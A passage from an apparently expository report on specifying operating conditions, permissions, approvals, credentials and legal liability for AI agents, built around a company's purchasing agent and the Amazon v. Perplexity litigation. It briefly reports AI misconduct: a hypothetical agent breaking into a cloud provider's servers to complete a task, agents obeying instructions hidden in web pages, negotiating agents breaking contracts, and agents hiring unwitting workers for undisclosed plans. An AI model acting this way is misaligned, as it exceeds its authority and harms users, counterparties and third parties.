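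Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. The corridor to another room is dim but still within the domain, provided the robot keeps its speed down. Being inside the domain therefore settles whether the robot may act, but not how freely. For that they use an "autonomy envelope", written as

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

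where ŵ is the system's estimate of the current situation, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how far the agent may go before a checkpoint. On an ordinary Wednesday, the purchasing agent might be allowed to make one payment before a person checks its work. If the supplier's account number has changed, Π would no longer include the payment tool. When conditions get worse, the envelope may only shrink.

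The case for this design rests on argument rather than experiment. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a system can check a plan against policy before observing the world, but must observe the world to check whether a room is open. They conclude that no single check can cover everything. This is a good reason to check the environment separately, but a weaker reason to use these particular five dimensions. They also list an unsolved problem that matters for any record, namely how to keep a guarantee valid as the world drifts from the conditions in which the agent was certified.

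*Agent Reliability Profiles* describes an agent's domain in terms closer to office work, covering the use case, the data, the operational scope, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The domain is one of four parts of a claim about an agent's reliability. The others are how autonomously the agent works, which classes of action it may and may not take, and the "control envelope" of safeguards around it, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs.

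The paper is also the most specific about evidence. At the lowest level of assurance, a bank compiles the claim from its own documents and settings without running anything. At the next level, the bank tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor tests it. Every important entry is labeled with its source: a measurement, a check of the actual configuration, a signed document, a named person's statement, or no evidence. If a policy allows only reading but the agent's credential also allows writing, the profile has to show the conflict. The scheme is still a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026.

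Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a formal definition. Their operational envelope has five components:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is again the set of permitted actions. Σ is the set of subjects the agent may reason about, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulations, and Λ the level of autonomy. The paper's example is a compliance agent at a financial firm, which may flag suspicious transactions and file reports but may not approve loans. Its Σ covers money laundering, identity checks and sanctions. One of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. A run complies only if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the permitted subjects, and satisfies every safety property and regulation. This definition is easy to turn into a program, but it has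 no separate element for money, time or a reachable human.

In a pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal tested a method of generating test scenarios from structured descriptions of an industry and its regulations. They produced 1,800 scenarios across banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology in the United States and Vietnam, and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, against 33.1% for a common method based on invented user personas. Its advantage over simply prompting a language model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot suggests that personas are a poor way to find regulatory cases, but it doesn't show that the formal structure caused the improvement or that agents given such a description behave better.

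### Where a list of conditions fails

In the same pilot, more than half of the requirements had no scenario, which shows how much a list can miss even when the rules are written down. Part of this gap was deliberate, because the researchers withheld 30% of the structured description from the generator to avoid a circular test.

A list of an agent's subjects can also include the right subject but omit a detail that matters. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which a screening agent missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Any sensible list of the agent's subjects would have included sanctions, but few people would have thought to add how the software spells names.

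Drivers meet surprises too, but a purchasing agent reads emails that anyone can send. *Agent Reliability Profiles* acknowledges that its list of domains can't be complete. It has 52 candidate use cases in finance so far, with more expected. The paper considers the problem even worse on platforms where thousands of employees build their own agents and the available tools vary from session to session. For these platforms it proposes a ceiling instead, which is a claim, enforced in software, about what no agent on the platform can do. For example, a company might guarantee that no agent can change a supplier's account number. It could make this guarantee without predicting every email, though a single counterexample would disprove it.

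For an individual agent, the usual solution is to list what is permitted and treat everything else as outside the domain, where the agent must stop, refuse or ask for help. This works only if the agent notices that it has left the domain. Tuesday's email arrived in an inbox the agent was supposed to read and was about a payment it was supposed to make, so nothing about its location or subject marked it as out of bounds. The list would need an explicit condition that the account number hasn't changed.

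Even a complete list of conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs, which matters when testing the agent. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%, even though both have covered every condition. Wiesbrock, who works on systems such as automated trains, therefore adds probabilities to the description of the domain.

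The same thing would happen with payments. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 99% of ordinary payments correctly, but only 60% of those that follow a change of account. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of 79.5%. If only one real payment in 100 follows a change of account, the average in use would be 98.6%. That average is accurate, but for a company about to send $60,000 to a new account, the relevant number is 60%. Rare conditions in which mistakes are expensive need their own pass mark. *Agent Reliability Profiles* includes such marks, called floors, and an agent that fails one can't get a profile, however good its average is.

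### Too few resources, or too many

An agent can run short of tools, credentials, money, time or people to ask for help. The description may need several entries for money, because the $180,000 budget, the $50,000 approval threshold and the balance in the bank account are separate limits. If the account holds only $40,000, the agent can't pay the deposit even with an approval code.

Too few resources can make a duty impossible for the agent to fulfil, however forcefully its instructions state it. On Gautschi, jobs that use idle machines free of charge stop after four hours, so an agent with a six-hour calculation and no budget for the normal queue can't finish it in one job. The purchasing agent can't pay the deposit on Wednesday if its credential expires on Tuesday. The company still owes the deposit, so it has to renew the credential or have an employee pay.

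Every unnecessary permission gives an agent another way to cause harm and so calls for another duty. Agents on Purdue's clusters have the same privileges as the person they work for, so their instruction files have to include rules against reading private keys, cancelling other people's jobs, and deleting folders in bulk without asking. An agent with no access to the keys wouldn't need a rule about them. When the task allows it, removing a permission is more reliable than writing a rule about its use, and it leaves less to monitor.

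### Singapore's limits on tools and access

IMDA takes this approach in version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. A coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation, for instance, may not need to search the web. IMDA also suggests that organisations consider making agents follow set procedures and limiting the damage from malfunctions, such as by running risky tasks in a closed environment. It prefers limits enforced in software to limits written in instructions, so a company that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should block the tool.

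Permissions should generally expire after a set time or session, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Purdue's arrangement follows this rule but not the recommendation to give an agent the minimum access it needs, since a user's full privileges are usually far more than one task requires. IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems make this difficult because their permissions are typically fixed, while an agent may need different ones as its task or the level of risk changes.

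The framework's payroll example shows how narrow a permission can be. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can access, which contribution rates and expense limits apply, and the most it can transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, so the design doesn't depend on the language model following an instruction. The case study doesn't report how often this has stopped a bad payment.

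The laptop company could issue a similar credential that allows one payment of up to $60,000 to the supplier's account on file and expires on Wednesday evening. The cap would limit the loss from a mistake. Restricting payment to the account on file would block a payment to Tuesday's new account number, unless someone had already changed the file.

Tight limits on access can make an agent less useful. Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams. If the engineers plan an upgrade, the system can warn them that a marketing event is scheduled for the same time. An agent with access only to engineering files would miss that. The company is much stricter with an agent that talks to outsiders. It gives that agent only a selected set of data, and staff check messages before the agent sees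 them. How much an agent can access should therefore depend partly on who can send it messages.

### When nobody can approve

A human approver is a resource that may be unavailable in the evening, at weekends or on flights. IMDA recommends requiring human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, and refusing the action by default if the approver can't be reached.

Refusing to pay keeps the deposit from a thief, but if the request is genuine, the company misses its deadline. Refusing by default is still sensible for most payments, because a late deposit is usually easier to put right than a stolen one. A company that adopts this default accepts that some payments will be late, but it can reduce their number by recording the approver's hours, a deputy, and when the agent should start asking for approval.

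A refusal must also cover whatever the agent tries next. A hypothetical case in IMDA's discussion paper on legal responsibility, summarised by the consultancy Access Partnership, involves a personal assistant agent that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The agent finds its usual route blocked and breaks into a cloud provider's servers. Suppose the user is asleep and can't answer a question. If the agent stopped, the user would lose a place in the class, which is minor compared with a break-in. A rule that covered only payments wouldn't have stopped this agent. The framework's broader default also refuses new kinds of action for which nobody has set an approval policy. This works only if something other than the agent's own judgement identifies the action as new. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the agent in the hypothetical is a computer-use agent, the kind whose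 possible actions are hardest to list.

An approver can also be present but provide little oversight. A manager who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles* would classify an agent by its approval logs, so an agent whose manager approves everything by reflex would count as more autonomous than it would based on its settings alone. Besides the manager's phone number, the record should therefore include how long she takes to approve requests and how often she rejects or changes them.

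### Assets to pay for harm

The money an agent can spend is different from the money available to compensate anyone it harms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses the assets available to pay for such harm. Because the agent owns nothing, the record should identify which person or company would have to pay and how much they could afford.

For the laptop purchase, this means the company's funds, any insurance, and whatever the vendor has agreed to cover. The vendor's contract may cap its liability at a small fraction of the possible loss, and an insurance policy may exclude payments that an employee or an agent made voluntarily to a thief. In the midnight case, the cloud provider might have a good claim against the user and still recover little, because a private person may not have enough savings or insurance to cover the losses from a break-in.

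Latham & Watkins reports IMDA's view that strict liability could help victims by sparing them disputes over how to divide responsibility, but could also create open-ended liability and moral hazard. Even when a claim is easy to prove, the victim can collect no more than the liable party's assets. If the agent can cause a loss far larger than those assets, the company can buy insurance or limit what the agent can do.

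### A record for the laptop purchase

The finance team might have filled in these two parts of the record by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The supplier's identity and authority need a separate part. The evidence column follows *Agent Reliability Profiles* in showing where each entry came from and which entries have no supporting evidence.

| Fact | Entry | Evidence | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live or test | Email, order system and payment tool are all live | A $1 transfer arrived on Monday | After any change to a tool |
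| Systems in scope | Can read the contract, supplier records and purchasing inbox; can place orders; can't edit supplier records | Permission settings | After any change in permissions |
| Rules | Current finance manual; supply contract and the law it names | Signed documents | When a new version appears |
| What the company can undo | The order, until Thursday noon; not the deposit | Contract and bank terms | Before each action |
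| What may change | The supplier's account number; the manager's availability | Finance manager's word | Before payment |
| Tools | Web search, email, order form, payment tool; no phone | Configuration | After any change to a tool |
| Credentials | One payment of up to $60,000 to the account on file, until 6 p.m. today | Permission settings; the test version rejected $60,001 | Before payment |
| Money | $174,000 committed, $6,000 of the budget left; $212,000 in the bank | Order and live balance | Before payment |
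| Time | Deposit due today; the bank's last transfer is at 3 p.m. | Contract and bank terms | At 11 a.m. |
| Approver | Finance manager until noon, then on a flight; unknown whether her deputy can issue codes | Manager's calendar; nothing for the deputy | At 11 a.m. |
| Assets to pay for harm | Company funds; up to $25,000 from the vendor; unknown whether insurance covers a payment to a thief | Bank balance and vendor contract; nothing for the insurance | Before payment |

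Several entries matter only when someone reads them together. The bank accepts transfers until 3 p.m., but the manager leaves at noon, so noon is the real deadline for an approval code unless her deputy can issue one. The finance rules require a phone call before any payment to a changed account, and the agent has no phone. So an employee has to call the supplier this morning about Tuesday's email, and the company still has to assign someone to do it.

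## Establishing who the counterparties are and what they have authorised

Anyone phoning the supplier about Tuesday's email needs to know which number to call and whom to ask for. The number in the email may belong to the thief. The number in the signed contract should reach the supplier, but if a warehouse worker answers and says the new account "sounds right", the company still can't rely on it, because a warehouse worker probably has no say over where customers send their money.

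The purchasing agent needs to know more about a counterparty than who it is. The table lists six facts about a counterparty and, for each, a discovery that would change what the agent must do.

| Fact | What the agent might discover | What the agent must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The email came from an address the supplier doesn't own | Ignore the new account number and report the email |
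| Person or AI agent | The supplier's sales representative is software | Get any unusual promise confirmed by a person |
| Whom it represents | The representative works for a broker, not the supplier | Pay the broker nothing unless the supplier has authorised it to collect the deposit |
| What it may agree to | The representative can't approve discounts above 5% | Treat an offer of 10% off as provisional until a manager at the supplier confirms it |
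| What it has consented to | The supplier's website forbids orders by AI agents | Stop using the website and ask an employee to place the order |
| Vulnerability | The seller is a private individual who seems confused about the price | Stop bargaining and hand the conversation to an employee |

Consent usually covers particular acts. A supplier that accepts orders from an agent by email hasn't agreed to let the agent log in to its stock database, and it may later withdraw its consent to the emails. This entry therefore needs a date and a description of what the supplier allowed.

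Vulnerability hardly matters when the supplier is a large company with its own lawyers, but it would matter if the agent were buying used laptops from the owner of a failing shop who writes that she is in hospital and hasn't read the contract. The law often protects consumers and people who can't understand a transaction, and the company using the agent may not want to take advantage of her even where the law allows it. The agent can respond to what she writes, but it shouldn't search for her medical history to find out whether she is vulnerable.

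### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law has long dealt with what a representative may agree to. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American account, in which an agent has the power to change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that the principal must then honour.

The law recognises two main sources of that power. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes it is authorised and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

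Suppose a human buyer did the purchasing agent's job. She has ordered laptops from this supplier for years under the title "head of purchasing". The company privately tells her to spend at most $180,000, and she orders $190,000 worth. She has no actual authority to exceed the limit, but she probably has apparent authority, because her title and past orders give the supplier good reason to think she can place this order. The contract would then bind the company, though it could discipline her for disobeying. If the company had written to the supplier about the limit beforehand, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that she had authority to exceed it.

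The rule depends on what the supplier believes because the supplier can't see the company's private instructions, while the company can easily disclose them. Without this rule, suppliers would have to check every order with senior management, and a company could escape a bad bargain by citing a limit that nobody outside the company had seen.

But the belief has to come from the principal's conduct. A stranger can't acquire authority just by claiming it, and nothing the supplier did suggests that the sender of Tuesday's email speaks for it. The company would have a better argument if the email had come from the supplier's usual billing address. Even then, a thief might have broken into the mailbox, so the finance rule about phoning would still be worth following.

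A counterparty therefore needs context too. The supplier needs to know which company the purchasing agent acts for, what it may order, and whom to call about an odd request. The company has much of this information, so it should send it before the agent starts work and correct it when something changes. If the company retires the agent on Friday without telling anyone, an order the agent had already scheduled for Monday might still bind the company.

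However, if the company discloses the limit, a supplier will know the agent can spend $180,000 and will have less reason to offer the laptops for $174,000. The company could instead announce that any order above $250,000 needs written confirmation. This would hide its budget but leave it exposed to mistaken orders between $180,000 and $250,000.

### Disputes over the comparison with human agents

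Legal scholars disagree about how much of this carries over to software. Desai and Riedl cite Jonathan Zittrain's call to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also finds the word appropriate, because a user delegates tasks to an AI agent much as a landlord delegates them to an estate agent. He notes that, unlike an estate agent, an AI agent also takes instructions from its developer, who sets limits on what it will do. The user can't change the developer's instructions.

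Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. Incentives and penalties help keep a human buyer within her limits, since she could lose her job for overspending, but Desai and Riedl see no point in managing software that way. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for engineering methods to do both.

Much of Desai and Riedl's answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, a supplier's ordering API might reject any order above the customer's credit limit, whatever the agent was trying to do. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the ways the law disciplines a human agent.

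They also find that the engineering of AI agents leaves out a human agent's duties to be loyal to the principal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they argue that developers should build these duties into training. If the purchasing agent's vendor earned a commission from one laptop supplier, for instance, the agent might favour that supplier. The company would need to ask the vendor about such payments, because the agent's messages might not reveal them.

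The argument about APIs is convincing where an agent has to use one, but weaker where the agent works through an ordinary web page, because its clicks may look like a customer's. An API also doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake within its limits. Desai and Riedl give the example of sales software that mistakenly sells a product for half its value.

In a similar case, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for the misleading information, without having to treat the chatbot as a legal agent. So even if software is only a tool, what the other side could reasonably believe may still matter. For example, a customer would have a stronger claim to a laptop listed at half price than to one listed at $8.70.

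### What an agent identifier contains and who issues it

A supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent has little basis for a reasonable belief. An agent identifier attached to the order can help. Chan and colleagues describe identifiers as an extension of watermarks, which mark only AI-generated text, images or audio. An identifier can also accompany an action such as an order or a payment.

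The simplest kind of identifier is a line of text that names the program making a request. Web browsers already send one, called a user-agent string, with each request. It works when whoever runs the program gives its real name, but anyone can write a false one.

For the laptop purchase, a fuller identifier might contain a serial number for the agent, the names of the company and the vendor, an expiry date, and a contact for complaints. The company could issue the identifier, which would be enough for a supplier that already knows the company, but a new supplier might want a bank or a business registry to confirm that the company exists. In either case, the identifier's reliability depends on the checks the issuer made.

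### How a principal can prove delegation

An identifier shows whose agent this is, but not what the agent may do. For that, the company can issue a delegation credential, a statement of the powers it has given the agent. It would normally carry a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The process could work as follows:

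1. The supplier gets the company's public key from a source it trusts, such as the signed contract.
2. The company signs a statement that the agent with a particular public key may order laptops for up to $180,000 until Friday.
3. The agent attaches the statement to its order and signs the order with its own secret key.
4. The supplier checks both signatures, the limit and the expiry date, and whether the company has withdrawn the statement.

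A thief who copies the statement can't use it to place a new order, because he doesn't have the agent's secret key. If the company allows the agent to delegate part of the work, the agent can sign a narrower statement for a second agent, and the supplier can trace the chain of signatures back to the company. But if the first agent shares its key, the supplier can't tell which of them signed. Chan and colleagues warn that nobody has a method for determining when one agent has created another.

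This statement would also reveal the budget. To avoid that, the company could wait until the agent has negotiated a price and then sign a statement for one order of 200 laptops at $174,000. A person or trusted program would then have to approve each order, which takes time but gives the company a chance to catch a mistake.

Signatures can also protect the company. If the contract had required the supplier to sign any change of bank details, the payment tool could have rejected Tuesday's email without a phone call.

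### What a valid credential can't prove

A valid signature shows that somebody used the right key, but not that they were allowed to sign for the company. A junior employee with access to the key could issue a credential for $1 million, and the supplier would see nothing wrong with the signature.

The signature also can't show that the agent understood its task. If the agent orders 200 laptops of the wrong model within its limit, every check will succeed. The checks will also succeed if the agent follows an instruction someone hid in a web page, because the order still comes from the company's agent and the agent is authorised to spend the money, even though the company never intended the purchase.

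A verified identity doesn't guarantee that a counterparty is honest or able to deliver. A registered company can take a deposit and go bankrupt the next day. The absence of an identifier also doesn't prove that a customer is human, since the customer may be an agent that doesn't identify itself as one.

Issuing a credential may also increase the company's own risk. If the company tells the supplier in a signed credential that the agent's limit is $180,000, the supplier has strong reason to believe that an order for $179,000 is authorised. If the agent places that order by mistake, the company will find it harder to get out of the contract than if it had sent no credential. This is another reason to keep the credential's limits tight.

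### Amazon against Perplexity

A customer may want an agent to shop for her on a website whose owner doesn't want agents there. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns such a conflict. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon for the user.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products wouldn't be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Amazon also alleged Comet falsely presented its activity as coming from Google Chrome. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

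In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon. It reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to FindLaw. A 2016 ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, was a precedent for requiring both. It held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their login details with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

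The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

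The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On their reading, the user accesses Amazon's computers using the tool, and Perplexity doesn't access them. The California claim failed for the same reason. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser.

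The court decided who was accessing Amazon, so it didn't need to rule on whether the customer's permission overrides Amazon's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's statement that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

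The judges also didn't decide how similar the Assistant is to older software. Perplexity compared it to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be responsible for that access. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He points out that if websites can bar visitors through their terms, people may break rules they never read, but also that Amazon had made its wishes very clear and could fairly expect the law to respect them.

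On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On December 1 a judge dismissed part of that complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Amazon hasn't won those claims, but the same assistant could turn out to be lawful on one device and unlawful on another.

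Amazon has also started to rely on its terms. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showed its users a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon blocked Muse anyway, so it evidently had another way to recognise at least some of Muse's visits.

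After this case, the company's record for the purchasing agent needs to show whether the supplier's terms allow AI agents and whether they require agents to identify themselves. If the terms forbid agents, the agent breaches them by using the website, even if an employee told it to, and the supplier may have a contract claim against the company. The record also needs to show which computer contacts the supplier. Ropes & Gray warns that the ruling may not protect an agent that communicates directly with another business's servers, as a purchasing agent running on its vendor's servers might.

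None of this cancels an existing debt. If the supplier bans agents from its website on Tuesday, the company still owes the deposit on Wednesday and has to pay it another way.

### People who don't know what they are working for

Sometimes the counterparty is a person the agent has hired. Krook describes how an agent with a credit card and an account on a freelance platform can message workers and pay them. One platform, RentAHuman, is designed for agents to hire people. In a listing from February 2026, an agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man waiting at the door of a Barcelona club. Krook notes that the platform discloses little about its operation and funding and that some users call it a scam, so it shows that such hiring is technically possible but not that it is common.

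These workers may see only their own part of a plan. Suppose the purchasing agent can't reach the supplier by phone and pays someone to visit its office. If the worker knows only that she must photograph the building, she will probably photograph the sign and leave, but if she knows that a $60,000 payment depends on whether the supplier still operates there, she may go in and ask. Seeing only her part of the plan could also lead her to enter a private yard because the agent wrongly told her that the owner had agreed.

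Her own responsibility probably depends on what she knew. Krook cites criminal law's innocent agent principle, under which someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime generally isn't guilty of it, because she lacks the necessary intent. The law ordinarily holds the person who used her responsible instead. If an AI agent devised the plan without its user's knowledge, there may be no such person, because the law doesn't attribute intent to software.

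Krook would hold both users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That would give workers a reason to question strange jobs, but it would also place some of the burden on the people with the least information. The deployer can reduce this problem beforehand by requiring the agent to tell workers that it is an AI agent, whom it acts for, what the task is for, and how to reach a human. If the purpose has to stay secret from the worker, a human should approve the job first. The deployer should also keep a record of what the agent told the worker, because the description of the task is the best evidence of what the worker could have known.

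### Identification and privacy

Every fact that helps a counterparty trust an agent also reveals something about the people behind it. If the purchasing agent uses the same identifier with every supplier, the suppliers could share information and learn what the company is buying and how urgently. An individual has more to lose, because a permanent identifier would let websites connect searches that a shopper's agent might make for medicine, a divorce lawyer and a new flat.

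A company that issues agent identifiers and checks them on every visit could end up with a record of users' browsing like the one alleged in a lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, two Californians allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, along with device and visitor identifiers that could link their browsing over time, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claims, which concern data sent to Perplexity rather than to the websites.

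Identification also lets platforms exclude agents. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity accuses Amazon of wanting to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Both could be right, since a website can use the same identifier to block a fraudulent agent or a useful one that costs it advertising revenue. A rule that requires agents to identify themselves doesn't by itself limit the reasons for turning them away.

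A partial solution is to disclose only the facts that a particular duty depends on. The laptop supplier needs the company's name for the contract and invoice, but not the name of the employee who typed the instruction. A shop selling age-restricted goods may only need proof that the buyer is an adult. An agent could also use a different identifier with each business. The issuer would keep a confidential list of who is behind each identifier and reveal a name only in a serious dispute.

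This arrangement moves the privacy risk to the issuer, whose list would be valuable to thieves and anyone else who wanted to track people. It also slows down a victim who needs a name quickly. An agent looking up the price of a laptop shouldn't have to identify its principal. For a $60,000 payment, each side has good reason to insist on knowing who the other is, and the company loses little privacy because the supplier already has its name on the contract.

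## Why the facts are often unavailable

On Wednesday morning, the record for the laptop purchase was still missing two facts. The finance team didn't know whether the manager's deputy could issue approval codes or whether the insurance covered a payment to a thief. A few phone calls would probably have answered both questions. Other facts are much harder to get, and the remedy depends on why they are missing.

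Some facts are unavailable because whoever has them withholds them. The vendor might know, for example, that its agent has already paid thieves at two other companies. The laptop company can ask about this, or make disclosure a condition of buying the agent.

Other facts are never recorded. Suppose the agent saw the supplier's real account number on a web page on Monday and kept no copy, and the page has since changed. By Thursday there may be nobody who can say what the page showed. There would be a record only if someone had decided before Monday that the agent should save what it reads.

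There are also facts nobody could have listed in advance, because nobody had imagined the situation. Disclosure and logging can't identify these facts beforehand, so the company needs a rule for what the agent does in unexpected situations.

### Facts split among several companies

HubSpot, a business software company, sells Breeze, which lets customers build agents by filling in templates. The underlying model comes from a third company, OpenAI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes the resulting agent as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers can't inspect how the model behaves.

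The company that supplies the model may see little of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by a model to use a tool) from customers' systems. The researchers had to study each call separately because they had no reliable way to link an agent's requests into one session. They couldn't tell whether a financial trade had gone through, or whether the customer's staff had reviewed an action afterwards. If the purchasing agent ran on Claude, Anthropic might not be able to tell whether the agent's payment tool was live or a dummy.

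The researchers couldn't observe human involvement or reversibility directly, so they used Claude to estimate that 73% of the calls had a human involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which inflates the 73%, but it also couldn't see any later review on the customer's side, which lowers it. The figures help describe a large number of agents, but they wouldn't establish who was supervising a particular payment.

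Other companies see different parts of what happened. Chan and colleagues point out that a tool's provider knows only about the requests that reach its own service. The firm behind the payment interface would see a $60,000 payment and an account number, but not the email that supplied the number.

Vendors could provide part of this missing information by attaching a session number to each request and noting whether the tools are live. Anthropic can already follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product, so the main difficulty is getting separate companies to share the information. They would have to agree on a format and accept that the others will learn more about their business.

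### Privacy and trade secrets

Organisations sometimes withhold information deliberately and for good reasons. An organisation that runs an agent can in principle see everything the agent receives, but Chan and colleagues note that it may choose not to store this to respect its users' privacy. Anthropic says privacy prevented its researchers from reading the underlying data to check Claude's classifications.

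Someone who sues over an agent's mistake may struggle to get the developer's proprietary code, according to IMDA. Its working group thought that cost, time and trade secrecy would often make it impractical to establish the full facts. Some members said that courts deal with difficult evidence all the time and could adapt the law gradually, but others thought the information gap between a claimant and an AI company was exceptional.

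Questions can often be answered without revealing the secret itself. The laptop company needs to know whether the agent remembers Monday's phone call on Wednesday, and the vendor can tell it without showing anyone the code. For harder questions, an independent expert could examine the code in confidence and report only the answer. Privacy can be protected the same way, since a model provider can learn that a payment tool is live without learning who is buying laptops.

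### When ignorance or silence pays

A vendor that never asks what its customers use its agent for has less to disclose, and it may hope to argue later that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Not asking protects it only partly, because the test in negligence law, as IMDA explains, is what a reasonable person knew or ought to have anticipated. A vendor that sells a purchasing agent ought to anticipate fraudulent invoices whether or not it asks about them.

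A vendor can also disclose a risk too vaguely to inform the customer. IMDA's group worried about a chain of disclaimers in which each company warns the next that agents may behave unexpectedly, until the end user is left with the risk. The laptop company can't add anything to its record from that warning. A specific finding, such as that the agent misses a changed account number in 40% of tests, would be more useful. The group wanted developers to describe an agent's capabilities and limits in language that end users could understand.

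Suppliers also have reasons to stay silent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on economic research in which one party avoids raising a problem because raising it would reveal private information. If the laptop supplier proposed a clause about late delivery, the company might guess that stock was low and buy elsewhere.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a manager can benefit from staying ignorant. An employee has less reason to study a decision if her manager knows enough to overrule her, so she may learn more about the job if he stays uninformed. They suggest that something similar might apply to future AI systems that act strategically, though they call this speculative. The model applies more obviously to people. For example, a finance director who wants the purchasing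 team to take its work seriously may decide not to read its files, and then knows little when something goes wrong.

Some counterparties lie, like the thief who sent Tuesday's email. Software counterparties may also break their promises. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language model agents negotiated contracts and then violated them when it was convenient. A promise of Friday delivery from a supplier's agent is therefore only weak evidence that the goods will arrive by then.

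False information can reach an agent even when the supplier has said nothing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by copying their public websites without their knowledge. Some listings showed prices and stock that didn't match the retailer's own site. A purchasing agent that relied on such a listing could order laptops that the retailer had never offered. Of the study's 695 cases, 224 involved unclear provenance of this general kind.

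Nobody can make every counterparty honest, so it falls to the deployer to check important facts with an independent source. A false entry is in one way more dangerous than a blank, because the finance team can at least see from a blank that somebody needs to make a call.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

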